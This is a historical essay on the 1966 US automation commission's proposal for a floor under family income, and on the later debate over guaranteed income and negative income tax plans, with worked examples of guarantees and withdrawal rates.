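# The 1966 US automation commission's proposal for a floor under family income, and its later uses

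## The automation scare of the 1960s and the commission it produced

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964 to study whether machines were putting Americans out of work and what the government should do about it. The economist Howard R. Bowen chaired the panel of fourteen private citizens. Its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, recommended a floor under family income, among many other measures. Writers on artificial intelligence and basic income still cite that proposal. Its meaning depends a good deal on how the members thought machines were affecting employment and whom they disagreed with.

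### Why people feared automation

At the end of the Korean War in 1953, about 3 percent of the American labor force was out of work. Unemployment then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each boom left it higher than the boom before. A ten-month recession began in April 1960, and unemployment went from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, according to a 2014 post on the blog Conversable Economist. In the winter of 1960–61, *Time* magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". The article conceded that nobody had separated the jobs lost to the recession from the jobs lost to machines. Many experts worried more about the next round of hiring, since the new industries had few openings for the unskilled and semiskilled workers whom machines were replacing.

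A year later, a reporter asked the president about a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy (1962) called full employment in a time of automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties" (*The President's News Conference*, February 14). He also thought a growing economy could absorb many of the displaced workers, a view close to the commission's conclusion four years later.

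Computers revived an old fear of machinery. Ben Seligman, research director of a retail clerks' union, counted 20,000 in use in the United States by 1963. In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, he cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, though he acknowledged that others disputed it. In a passage reprinted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner went further and warned that machines were gradually making human labor itself redundant. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls the mood of the mid-1960s an "automation panic".

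### The "Triple Revolution" memorandum

On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that took the fear of automation to its logical conclusion. Its more than thirty signatories included Seligman, Heilbroner, the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, the student activist Tom Hayden and Robert Theobald, an economist who had recently published a book on free markets and income. The memorandum described revolutions in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", but most of it was about cybernation, the committee's term for the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine.

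The committee argued that an industrial economy distributes purchasing power mainly through jobs, while cybernation makes almost unlimited output possible with less and less labor. People who lose their jobs therefore also lose their claim on what the machines produce, and have to live on relief. Because they can buy so little, firms produce less than they could, and other workers lose their jobs as a result. In this view, tying income to jobs holds back production as well as keeping people poor. The committee concluded that society should commit itself unconditionally to providing "every individual and every family with an adequate income as a matter of right".

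The committee cited growth in output per man-hour of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 percent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work but had none, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring unemployment down to an acceptable level. The committee expected demand on that scale to become harder to find every year.

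The argument depends heavily on that last belief. Mainstream Keynesian economists made much the same calculation but thought that tax cuts and public spending could fill the gap. If they were right, the link between jobs and income was not in danger, at least for the moment.

The committee did not expect work to disappear at once. For the transition it proposed public works, up to a million new low-cost homes a year, new transit systems and the training of an extra 100,000 teachers a year. Theobald and James Boggs, an auto worker and author, dissented from this part, arguing that machines would fill the new conventional jobs too.

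### Three kinds of income guarantee

The committee proposed a right to an income but did not specify an amount or say how a recipient's earnings would affect it, so quite different schemes would fit its wording.

"Guaranteed income" was the general name in the 1960s for any scheme that assures everyone a minimum income. A negative income tax is one such scheme: the tax system pays people with low incomes, and the payment shrinks as their earnings rise. The government sets a guarantee, which a family with no earnings receives in full, and a withdrawal rate, the share of each extra dollar earned that comes off the payment:

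payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $3,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, figures chosen only for illustration, a family that earns $2,000 has its payment reduced by $1,000 to $2,000 and ends up with $4,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $6,000. This is the break-even income, which equals the guarantee divided by the withdrawal rate.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, whatever their income and whether or not they work. A surgeon receives the same sum as someone with no job, though the surgeon may well pay it back in taxes. The final distribution of income can therefore be much like that under a negative income tax, even though the payment itself does not shrink as income rises.

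| Scheme | Who receives a payment | Does it fall as earnings rise? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Family or individual |
| Negative income tax | People below the break-even income | Yes, at the withdrawal rate | Usually the family |
| Universal basic income | Everyone | No | The individual |

The commission's term, "income floor", is looser than any of these. It means a minimum family income that public policy maintains, through whatever programme.

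### Congress creates the commission

Plans for a commission predate the memorandum, which suggests that the memorandum did not produce it. The bills in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a July hearing, go back to a proposal by Senator Jacob Javits in July 1963. Johnson (1964), in *State of the Union*, called for "a high-level commission on automation" in January. Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, sent Congress a draft bill on March 9, thirteen days before the committee wrote to him. The committee knew of the plan, and in its covering letter it commended the new commissions but predicted that such tactics would fall short.

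Several rival bills would have seated members of Congress or officials alongside private citizens. The Council of Economic Advisers told the U.S. Senate that a mixed body suits a problem that people already understand, but that the country first needed outside experts to define this one. Congress agreed, and *Public Law 88-444* (1964), which Johnson signed on August 19, provided for fourteen members from outside the government, with at least four drawn equally from labor and management. The law allowed them up to $1 million and called for a final report by January 1, 1966.

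The act gave the commission five tasks: to assess the pace of technological change; to describe its effects on production and employment, including the jobs it was likely to displace over the next ten years; to identify community needs that new technology could meet; to work out how to steer technology toward those needs; and to recommend what federal, state and local governments should do. The act does not mention a guaranteed income. The closest it comes is an instruction to find ways to share the costs of change and soften its impact on displaced workers.

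Johnson appointed the members in December 1964, and they met for two days a month from January. Besides Bowen, the scholars were the sociologist Daniel Bell, the labor lawyer Benjamin Aaron and Robert Solow, an MIT economist known for his work on growth. The three union presidents were Walter Reuther of the auto workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists. The business members were Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Philip Sporn, who had run a large electric utility, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who replaced a member who had died. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them. The other members were the consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, Robert Ryan, who worked in regional development, and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil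 rights organization.

### Bell against the believers in cybernation

In August 1965, before the commission reported, Bell attacked the Ad Hoc Committee in "The Bogey of Automation", an essay in The New York Review of Books. He complained that its members argued from striking examples, such as a print shop or a coal mine, when the question concerned the whole economy. If machines were replacing workers at a revolutionary rate, he argued, output per man-hour should be rising sharply. It had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3 percent since, but much of the acceleration came from farming, as surplus workers left the land for factory jobs. In manufacturing the postwar figure was only 2.5 percent. He also cited a survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, where computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years, no more than 2 percent of whom had lost their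 jobs.

Donald Michael, a social scientist whose writings on cybernation Bell had criticized, replied in The New York Review of Books that November. He objected that national averages hide the cases that matter, and that a technology in its early stages was unlikely to show up in such crude statistics. He said organizations had needed ten years just to learn how to use computers. He also doubted that the American economy could reach full employment without a war.

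Bell's reply, in the same issue of The New York Review of Books, was rude and in places effective. He noted that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had enjoyed ten years of full employment in peacetime. Previewing the commission's findings, he added that any technology not already in use was unlikely to have a substantial effect on the economy before 1975.

The commission could not refute Michael's argument with productivity figures, because a record of the past does not rule out a later break. It could, however, point to the delay between discovery and commercial use. One of its studies followed 20 major innovations and found that this delay had shrunk from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after the Second World War. Since even 14 years was a long time, the commission inferred that nearly everything capable of changing the economy by the mid-1970s was already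 visible. The inference covered only about a decade, the period Congress had asked about.

### What the commission concluded about unemployment

The commission began its first chapter by rejecting the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity was about to make gainful employment obsolete. It named nobody, though the description fits the memorandum fairly well. It also rejected complacency. Output per man-hour in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year in the decades before 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farms, the rate had increased from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. At 3 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years. The commission saw this as a real acceleration, but it found no sharp break in the past and thought one unlikely in the next decade.

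The commission used an accounting rule to explain why unemployment had stayed so high. Unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, minus any decline in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 the labor force grew faster than before, but output growth fell from 5.2 percent a year to 2.4 percent. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. The commission blamed "passive public policy" for the shortfall in growth.

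Meanwhile, unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 after the tax cuts and other fiscal measures of early 1964. It was 5.1 percent when the act passed and 4.0 percent as the commission finished writing. This drop is strong evidence against the Ad Hoc Committee's belief that government could no longer raise demand fast enough, but weaker evidence on Michael's doubt about war, because Bowen wrote in his introduction that he expected the fighting in Vietnam to push unemployment lower still.

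The commission still took the jobs lost to machines seriously. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote. Farm employment had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left had, in its words, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". On average 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year. Weak demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long, while technology helped determine who they were. Nor would demand grow fast enough on its own. With productivity likely to rise by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to hold unemployment steady, and the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

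Reuther, Beirne and Hayes, joined by Hoffman and Young, commented that the report lacked urgency. They pointed to the rise of more than 50 percent in the trend of productivity growth and to the coming surge in the labor force. They still broadly endorsed the analysis and agreed that the problems of the next decade had economic solutions, but wrote that the obstacles were "essentially political". Sporn and Haggerty, by contrast, complained that their colleagues had given technology too little credit, though no member argued that work was coming to an end.

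Full employment, however, would not help all of the poor. Bowen noted that nearly 35 million Americans lived below the poverty level in 1963, and that about half of them were in households whose breadwinner already worked full time.

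## What the commission proposed for family incomes

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress proposed different remedies for low income depending on how well people could compete for work. For workers with reasonably attractive skills, it relied on tax cuts and public spending to keep demand high. For people who could not compete successfully even in a strong labor market, it wanted government-funded jobs. It proposed an income floor "at an acceptable level" for those who "cannot or should not participate in the job economy", including the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner.

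The commission put the income floor last because its members expected that most people would never need it. They wrote that nearly everyone should earn a living and wants to, because little else gives the same dignity and self-respect.

### Jobs before income

The members agreed unanimously that successful adjustment to new technology depended above all on enough total income and employment. They urged the government to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967, but accepted that raising demand alone could not provide jobs for everyone without pushing up prices. They described the labor market as a queue in which employers hire from the front and reach further back as the economy strengthens. Public service employment would start at the back, with jobs fitted to the people employers would hire last.

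In the Employment Act of 1946, Congress had promised useful work for everyone "able, willing, and seeking to work". The commission wanted the government to keep that promise as an employer of last resort. It proposed a five-year program, beginning with perhaps $2 billion for about 500,000 full-time jobs, or $4,000 a job. The federal government would supply most of the money, while states, cities and nonprofit institutions could do much of the hiring. Employers would pay at least the federal minimum wage, except possibly to young people, and hold the new employees to regular standards. The commission estimated that 5.3 million such jobs needed doing, including 1.3 million in "national beautification" and 1.2 million in hospitals and health services.

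It also argued that employing the unemployed was "almost costless" in one important sense, because people without jobs consume but do not produce. That is true of the economy's resources, but the federal government would still have had to find the $2 billion. The first 500,000 jobs would have been enough for only about an eighth of the average number of people unemployed in 1964.

### Why the commission wanted a floor

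In support of the floor, the commission argued that rising productivity had brought the United States to the point where every citizen could have a decent standard of living at a cost the economy could "easily bear". It conceded that the people who most needed help were "not necessarily victims of technological progress", and said its concern was "for economic progress, not fear of technological change". It took up their case partly for completeness, and partly because technology had created the wealth that would pay for the help.

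The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had also argued from abundance, but it wanted a right to an income because it thought jobs could no longer distribute that abundance. The commission thought jobs could still do so for nearly everyone. Its argument for an income floor required high output per person, but did not require that machines had put anyone out of work.

The existing programs fell well short of providing a floor under family income. The better part of the system was social insurance, which pays benefits related to past wages, as a matter of right and without a means test. At most half of the more than $28 billion it paid out in fiscal year 1964–65 went to people below the poverty line. Unemployment insurance replaced about 35 percent of a worker's former earnings on average. In the five European countries that one of the commission's studies covered, the figure was almost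 always above 50 percent. Old-age, survivors' and disability benefits averaged less than $1,000 a year per recipient. The commission wanted all these benefits raised. It also worried that the payroll tax that funded them would become a growing burden on people with low incomes.

The commission criticized public assistance, the means-tested programs usually called welfare, much more harshly. A family on welfare received the difference between a minimum standard and its own resources, so it lost a dollar of aid for every dollar it earned. The commission called this an "absurd consequence", equivalent to a 100 percent tax on earnings. In many communities, the program for families with dependent children excluded any household with an able-bodied man. This "man in the house" rule gave a destitute father a reason to desert his family. The program paid an average of $34 a month per person, and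 some states paid as little as a quarter of that. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance, and fewer than a third of the 15 million poor children did.

### A firm goal and a tentative method

In the summary at the end of its report, the commission recommended "that economic security be guaranteed by a floor under family income". The floor would consist of better wage-related benefits and a broader system of income maintenance for families who could not provide for themselves. The summary contains no conditions and does not mention a negative income tax.

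The members were much more careful in the chapter on income, where they wrote that detailed recommendations on income maintenance were not their job. They asked Congress to review the whole system and then to look at "wholly new approaches". In particular, they wanted Congress to give "serious study" to a minimum income allowance, their name for a negative income tax. They wrote that the program, "if found feasible", should move by stages toward making means-tested welfare unnecessary.

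The two passages are compatible, since the commission committed itself to a floor but was unsure how best to provide one. Almost at once, though, some readers relied on the summary and others on the request for study. In *Income Without Work* (1966), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the journalist Henry Hazlitt wrote that the commission had recommended "guaranteed incomes for all", which makes the proposal sound more settled than it was. Peel (1967), in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a Library of Congress briefing for Congress, quoted only the passage about serious study, which leaves out the commitment.

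It is less clear whom the floor was for. At different points the commission described people outside the job economy, families "unable to provide for themselves", and families "with inadequate earnings". Only the last phrase plainly includes the working poor, whose households held about half of all poor Americans. A negative income tax would include them automatically, because it pays according to income, whatever the reason for it. Higher payments under existing welfare programs would not have reached most of them.

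The members liked the negative income tax partly because it fitted the tax system. Under the law at the time, a family of five paid no tax whether its income was $500 or $3,500. The scheme would extend the tax schedule below zero, so the poorer family would receive more. The commission named Milton Friedman of Chicago, James Tobin of Yale and Robert Lampman of Wisconsin as economists who had worked out versions of it.

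No member filed a dissent from the family income proposals, including Philip Sporn, who objected strongly to a separate proposal for a national body on goals. This is reasonable evidence of broad support, though the letter accompanying the report refers only to "general agreement", not to each member's endorsement of every detail.

### The arithmetic of a full floor

The commission said the payments should eliminate the gap between a family's income and an explicit minimum. They should also avoid what it saw as the fault of most other systems, which paid some money to people who were not poor. To preserve the incentive to work, only part of the allowance should be taken away as earnings rose.

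An example in Hazlitt's essay shows why no scheme can do all three. He imagined a married man with two children who earned $2,500 a year from "nasty and irregular work". He then supposed that the government guaranteed the family $3,130, the official poverty line for a nonfarm family of four.

If the payment fills the gap between a family's earnings and the guarantee, the withdrawal rate (the share of earnings subtracted from the guarantee) is 100 percent. With a guarantee of $3,130 and earnings of $2,500, the family receives $630, which brings its income to $3,130. If the father quits, the government pays the full $3,130 and the family's income stays the same. In Hazlitt's account, the man is happy with his $630 check for a day, then realizes he is working for nothing.

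With a lower withdrawal rate of 50 percent, the family loses $1,250 of its guarantee and receives $1,880. Its total income is $4,380, which is $1,250 more than if the father did not work. But payments now continue until earnings reach $3,130 ÷ 0.5 = $6,260. (Hazlitt mistakenly printed $6,240.) Median family income in the United States was $6,569 in 1964, so a program meant for the poor would have paid something to families not far below the median.

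The government could keep the 50 percent rate and stop payments at the poverty line by halving the guarantee, which is essentially Friedman's plan. The same family would then receive only $315, and a family with no earnings would have to live on half the poverty-line income.

| Plan for a family of four | Income with no earnings | Income with earnings of $2,500 | Payments end at earnings of |
|---|---|---|---|
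| Full guarantee, 100 percent withdrawal | $3,130 | $3,130 | $3,130 |
| Full guarantee, 50 percent withdrawal | $3,130 | $4,380 | $6,260 |
| Half guarantee, 50 percent withdrawal | $1,565 | $2,815 | $3,130 |

Changing the payment schedule does not solve the problem. Suppose that a family with no earnings receives the full $3,130 and that a family earning $3,130 receives nothing. Both end up with $3,130, so the second family's earnings only replace the payments it has lost. A lower rate on the first thousand dollars of earnings would require a rate above 100 percent on some later earnings. If the government instead paid on the generous terms of the second plan but stopped at the poverty line, a family that crossed the line by earning one more dollar would lose about $1,565. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, calls such a sudden loss a "notch".

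Taken literally, the commission's wish to close the gap entirely would have brought back the 100 percent tax that the commission had called absurd a page earlier. Tobin, Pechman and Mieszkowski (1967) observed in *Is a Negative Income Tax Practical?* that some plans for a guaranteed income keep the old welfare tax on earnings, "disguised as a federal commitment to make up any gap".

### What the money would buy

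The commission gave costs ranging from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, and the cheapest and most expensive programs had little in common.

For $2 billion, the Treasury could pay families who owed no tax 14 percent of the amount by which their exemptions and deductions exceeded their income. A family of four had $3,000 in exemptions and deductions, so with no income it would receive $420 a year. For $5 to $8 billion, the government could fill half of the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line. If the line stood at $3,000, the same family would receive $1,500.

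Replacing welfare with either of the cheaper plans would have left many of the poorest people with less money. Peel reprinted a comparison by the economist George Hildebrand, who found that welfare for families with dependent children paid an average of $420 a year per person. The 14 percent plan would have paid $105 per person and the half-gap plan $375. The elderly on welfare would have lost more, since they received $941 on average. Families in states that paid very little welfare would have gained from either plan.

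A floor near the poverty line would have put the cost at the top of the range. Tobin and two colleagues, Joseph Pechman and Peter Mieszkowski, estimated the cost of four plans using population and income figures for 1962. The more generous schedule guaranteed a family of four $2,600, about $500 below the poverty line. With a 50 percent withdrawal rate, it would have cost $26 billion, or about $20 billion after savings on other programs and a broader definition of income. Cutting the rate to a third, to reward work more, would have raised the gross cost to $49.3 billion, close to the $51.4 billion the federal government expected to raise from the individual income tax in fiscal year 1966.

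These figures make "easily" look optimistic as a description of the politics, but they do not refute the commission's belief that the economy could bear the cost, because a transfer changes who can buy goods and does not use them up as a war does. Tobin and colleagues admitted that low cost, adequate allowances and a low withdrawal rate might conflict, at least at first. They recommended starting with the cheaper schedule, which guaranteed a family of four $1,600, at a 40 percent withdrawal rate. They hoped that states with a high cost of living would add to it and that Congress would improve it later.

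### Would people stop working?

Hazlitt's example of the $630 check is a sound objection to a guarantee that fills the whole gap between a family's income and the poverty line. The objection also applies to people who earn somewhat more than the poverty line. A man who earned $3,500 would be only $370 better off than a neighbor who had not worked all year, and might well wonder why he bothered to work.

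This objection is weaker against the commission's proposal, which would have reduced the allowance only partially as earnings rose. Hazlitt conceded in the FEE essay that a plan like Friedman's would do less harm. But he predicted that voters would soon demand an "adequate" minimum, so that the half guarantee would grow into a full one and payments would reach people much higher on the income scale. Arithmetic cannot show whether this political forecast is right.

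Supporters also replied, in Peel's summary, that welfare already guaranteed an income to those who qualified and took away a dollar for every dollar they earned, so a negative income tax would improve their incentive to work. That is clearly right for people on welfare. Congress moved in this direction with amendments in 1967 that required states, from July 1969, to ignore the first $30 of a welfare family's monthly earnings and a third of the rest.

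But most poor people were not on welfare. The father in Hazlitt's example probably would not have qualified, since he was able-bodied and lived with his family. He owed no income tax either. A 50 percent withdrawal rate would be new to him, and it would come with a payment that made work less necessary. Moffitt, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, shows that the same effect occurs at higher incomes. Lowering the withdrawal rate encourages current recipients to work, but it also makes better-off families eligible for the first time, and some of them cut their hours. The total amount of work can therefore rise or fall.

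Moffitt illustrates this with simulations of single mothers guaranteed half the poverty line. If the mothers respond weakly to incentives, a 100 percent withdrawal rate reduces work by 0.81 hours a week compared with no program, and a 75 percent rate reduces it by 0.49 hours. If they respond strongly, lowering the rate from 100 to 75 percent slightly increases the loss, from 2.06 hours to 2.22. Tobin and colleagues had already said in 1967 that nobody could predict even the direction of the effect without "experience or experiment". The commission's assurance that a partial reduction could preserve the incentive to work was therefore fair as a comparison with welfare, but it was unproven for the much larger number of poor people who had never received welfare.

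### Questions left to Congress

The commission listed several design problems it had not solved. Congress would have to decide which kinds of income would reduce the allowance and whether retired people on social security could claim it. If they could not, the members wrote, their minimum social security benefit should at least match the guarantee. People receiving unemployment compensation or veterans' pensions had earned them through past work or service, so they should presumably be eligible, with those payments counted as income. Congress might ignore state welfare payments and let each state decide how much to add. Large differences between states would then continue, but above a national minimum.

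Tobin and colleagues later gave much the same answers but raised harder questions. They thought the most difficult problem might be deciding who belongs to a family, because a large household could sometimes collect more by splitting in two. They also wanted to count wealth, because a man with $100,000 of IBM stock received less than $1,000 a year in dividends, and one such claimant could discredit the program. They suggested reducing a family's allowance by a tenth of its net worth above a generous exemption. The commission had imagined monthly checks, but they wanted to pay weekly or twice a month because poor families have little to fall back on.

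As an economy grows, tax revenue tends to rise faster than government spending, which holds back further growth. The commission proposed to phase in the allowances as the government needed to offset this effect, known as fiscal drag. The members pointed out that this was one of the few ways for people with the lowest incomes to share in a tax cut. But this timing also meant that the poor might wait a long time, particularly if the Vietnam War used up the surplus revenue first.

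The three union presidents, Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, fully supported the goal of making means-tested welfare unnecessary, but they worried about the transition. In a comment that Whitney Young of the National Urban League joined, they warned that states too often cut welfare payments when recipients got money from elsewhere, so a small federal allowance might leave a family no better off. Until the full program was in place, they wanted federal minimum standards for every welfare payment that Washington helped to finance, and a new national program for needy people who did not fit the existing categories. They also asked for minimum social insurance benefits above the poverty level. All of these measures could be adopted before Congress finished studying the negative income tax.

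## The case for and against a guaranteed income, 1966 to the early 1970s

On December 9, 1966, ten months after the commission reported, the US Chamber of Commerce held a symposium on the guaranteed income. Robert Theobald, Milton Friedman and James Tobin each defended his own plan. Henry Hazlitt and Thomas Curtis, a Republican congressman, spoke against the idea. The three supporters wanted the government to send money to people with low incomes, but they disagreed about why, how much, and which existing programs the payments could replace.

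### Theobald's right to an income

Theobald, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, held to its forecast that jobs would run out. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, he predicted rising unemployment, especially among unskilled, older and very young workers, and wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result". He noted that employers had vacancies while millions of people had no job, and concluded that many of the unemployed could not be hired at any wage society would accept. He also concluded that the government could reach full employment only by letting prices rise.

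Theobald wanted the income to be a constitutional right because he feared that officials who could stop the payments could control people who had no other means of support. Under his plan, no agency or court could suspend the income of any citizen, or of anyone who had lived in the country for five years. He took the idea partly from Thomas Jefferson, who believed that a man had to be able to live off his own land to be free. There was no longer enough land for everyone, so Theobald proposed a claim on the output of machines instead. This part of his case is strong even if automation comes slowly, since it applies to anyone who depends on the state.

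Theobald's plan made much less sense without the forecast that jobs would become scarce. Peel, in the briefing she prepared for Congress, gave his figures as $1,050 a year for each adult and $650 for each child, or $3,400 for a couple with two children. The family could keep only ten cents of each dollar it earned, so a year of low-paid work that earned $2,000 would raise its income by $200, to $3,600. Discouraging people from working would hardly matter if there were few jobs, but it mattered a great deal in 1966, when unemployment was about 4 percent. Theobald himself came to think that some of the negative income tax plans rewarded work less clumsily.

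Events in the rest of the decade contradicted Theobald's forecast. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated in *Combating Poverty in a Prosperous Economy*, a chapter of its January 1969 report, that the number of poor Americans had fallen by 12 million since 1963. The number of poor households headed by a working-age man with job experience fell by 400,000 a year between 1964 and 1966, whereas it had not fallen at all from 1959 to 1961. The government could plainly still create jobs, although Theobald could fairly reply that it had relied on a war and on inflation to do so. Consumer prices were rising by more than 5 percent a year by 1969.

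Edward Schwartz, another of the planners in Peel's survey, had no interest in cybernation but still wanted an absolute right to $3,000 a year for a family of four. He thought a federal guarantee was the only proper way to treat poverty. He also thought it should include a reward for working only if experience showed a need for one, though the public might insist on it.

### Three negative income taxes

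Friedman, Tobin and Robert Lampman, the three economists the commission had named, also based their case on poverty. They objected that American welfare programs helped only people who were poor for an approved reason. Their argument did not depend on whether machines were destroying jobs.

The 1969 figures support the case for an income floor rather well. The Council of Economic Advisers found that prosperity had most helped families who could respond by working. By 1967, about 59 percent of poor households were headed by elderly people, disabled people or women with children, and growth did much less for them. The Council expected the annual fall in poverty to slow, and concluded that some form of income maintenance was necessary.

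Peel set out the details of each plan, using the tax law and prices of the mid-1960s:

| Plan | Guarantee for a family of four | Withdrawal rate | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theobald | $3,400 | 90 percent | By stages, social security, unemployment compensation, public assistance and housing subsidies |
| Friedman | $1,500 | 50 percent | Nearly all welfare and social insurance, public housing, farm price supports |
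| Tobin | $1,600 | 33⅓ percent | Public assistance, and ideally public housing and medical aid |
| Lampman (one of several versions) | $1,500 | 50 percent | Part of public assistance |

Friedman's and Tobin's guarantees look almost the same, but Tobin's lower withdrawal rate made his plan far more generous to people with jobs. A family of five that earned $3,000 would end up with $3,350 under Friedman's plan and $4,000 under Tobin's. Friedman's plan would have cost between $7 billion and $9 billion in 1964, and Tobin put the cost of his own at $14 billion before savings. Tobin thought his guarantee was inadequate. He wanted allowances large enough for families to pay market rents and buy medical insurance, and he thought a plan that generous might cost as much as $25 billion a year.

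Friedman and Tobin disagreed much more about which existing programs a guaranteed income should replace. Friedman, who distrusted government programs, wanted to replace the whole "grab-bag of relief and welfare measures", in which he included old-age insurance. He objected that farm price supports and urban renewal often helped people who were not poor and hurt some poor people. His plan would have paid $450 a year to a single person under 65 with no earnings, and he expected private charity to take care of special hardship. Tobin would have kept social insurance and left old people out of his plan, raising their minimum social security benefits to match the guarantee.

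Lampman worked on a range of smaller schemes and wanted social insurance to continue. One scheme would have cost about $4 billion and was meant for people who already had some income, mostly the working poor and social security recipients. A family of four would receive $750 until its other income reached $1,500. The payment would then fall by 50 cents for each further dollar, reaching zero when income reached $3,000. The scheme would have done little for a family with no income.

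Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* points out that conservatives and socialists could therefore support the same mechanism without wanting the same welfare state. A family that lived in public housing and drew unemployment insurance might gain a good deal from Tobin's plan and lose from Friedman's. The Ripon Society, a group of young Republicans, proposed guaranteeing a family of four $2,750, more than Tobin did.

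### Hazlitt on rights and on old programs

Hazlitt thought the fear of vanishing jobs was as old as the Industrial Revolution and had always been wrong. In his FEE essay of July 1966, he noted that unemployment had averaged a little under 5 percent for twenty years without rising, that two-thirds of the jobless were usually out of work for ten weeks or less, and that total employment had set a record in nearly every one of those years. He also argued that if Theobald were right and the country could produce all it wanted in half the time, everyone could work only in the mornings. He saw no reason for half the population to work full-time to support the other half.

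The question is a good one, and Theobald's plan did not address it. But Hazlitt assumed that half a day's work would still pay enough to live on.

His moral objection was that one person's right always places an obligation on somebody else, as a creditor's right to be paid obliges the debtor to pay. Income consists of goods and services that people have to produce, so he argued that a right to an income whether or not one is willing to work is a right to part of what others have earned. The government, he wrote, can break the link between work and income for one person only by taking some of another person's income.

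Theobald's supporters replied that social security already moved income from people who produce to people who no longer do. That shows that Americans accepted such transfers, but it does not answer Hazlitt's objection about people who could work and refuse. The commission had mostly avoided this objection by describing its floor as help for people who "cannot or should not" work. The objection also applies to the negative income tax, because a scheme that bases payments only on income will pay some people who have decided not to work. Anyone who thinks that is unjust has a reason to reject Friedman's plan as well as Theobald's, whatever the effect on the total amount of work done.

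Hazlitt also predicted that a guaranteed income would add to the old programs rather than replace them. In the 1930s, supporters of unemployment insurance and social security had promised that these programs would make relief unnecessary, yet public assistance grew from $657 million in 1936 to $4,736 million in 1963. Prices more than doubled over the same period, so spending roughly tripled in real terms. He expected the guarantee itself to expand too, as workers just above the line complained of unfair treatment, until the only "fair" stopping place was to give everybody the full sum whatever they earned. That would be a universal basic income, although he did not use the term.

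Friedman had once had a similar worry, that a majority would vote itself benefits at the expense of a wealthier minority. He came to believe that a negative income tax was less open to this than other programs, because it was general and tied to the ordinary income tax.

Hazlitt objected that a tax return shows last year's income, while a family needs help when the father falls ill or loses his job. Tobin's plan dealt with most of this problem by having families declare the income they expected, receive regular payments and settle any difference at the end of the year. But poor families often have unpredictable incomes, and those who guessed too low would then owe the government money.

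### Leontief and the horses

The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the commission's report in "Primer for the Great Society", published in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He liked the report's recommendations better than its reasoning. He called the suggestion that Congress study a negative income tax the "most radical" of them, but he thought the commission's members had avoided the question that such a tax might answer.

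The commission had reasoned that if demand is high enough, workers who lose their jobs to machines will find others, provided they are able and willing to move. Leontief replied that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, had once held the same view but abandoned it. In 1821, Ricardo wrote that machinery could injure the laboring class even while landowners and capitalists gained.

Leontief used the history of horses to explain how. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, reaching about twenty million. Their working year fell from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920, and they ate increasingly well. He imagined a national horse commission meeting in 1907. Its staff would have reported steady growth in employment and in oats per head, and calculated how much demand had to rise to keep every horse busy. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses. Output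 per horse on farms would have soared as the horses disappeared. No amount of government spending would have saved their jobs, though Leontief added that any horses that owned stocks and bonds would have done very well.

Leontief's main point was that technological unemployment concerned how the national product is divided between people who sell their labor and people who own capital. Raising demand increases the product but does not determine who gets it. Unlike horses, people could also vote to change the division, and he expected politics to matter more and more in deciding incomes.

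The comparison is effective against the commission's reliance on past trends, since the 1907 staff would have found no warning in their figures. It is much weaker as a description of 1966. Leontief gave no evidence that labor's share of income was falling, and people, unlike draft horses, can learn new kinds of work. The commission had also limited its forecast to about ten years.

Leontief wrote that minimum income payments, "if taken seriously", could by themselves offset any effect of labor-saving technology on labor's share. The plans then under discussion were too small for that. If machines cut the pay of a man with a wife and two children from $7,000 a year to $4,000, Friedman's plan would pay the family nothing, because its payments stopped at an income of $3,000, and Tobin's would pay about $267. Both plans were designed to lift people out of poverty, and a worker can lose much of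 his pay to machines without becoming poor. Only a guarantee several times larger, or some way of giving workers a share of the capital, would have the effect Leontief described.

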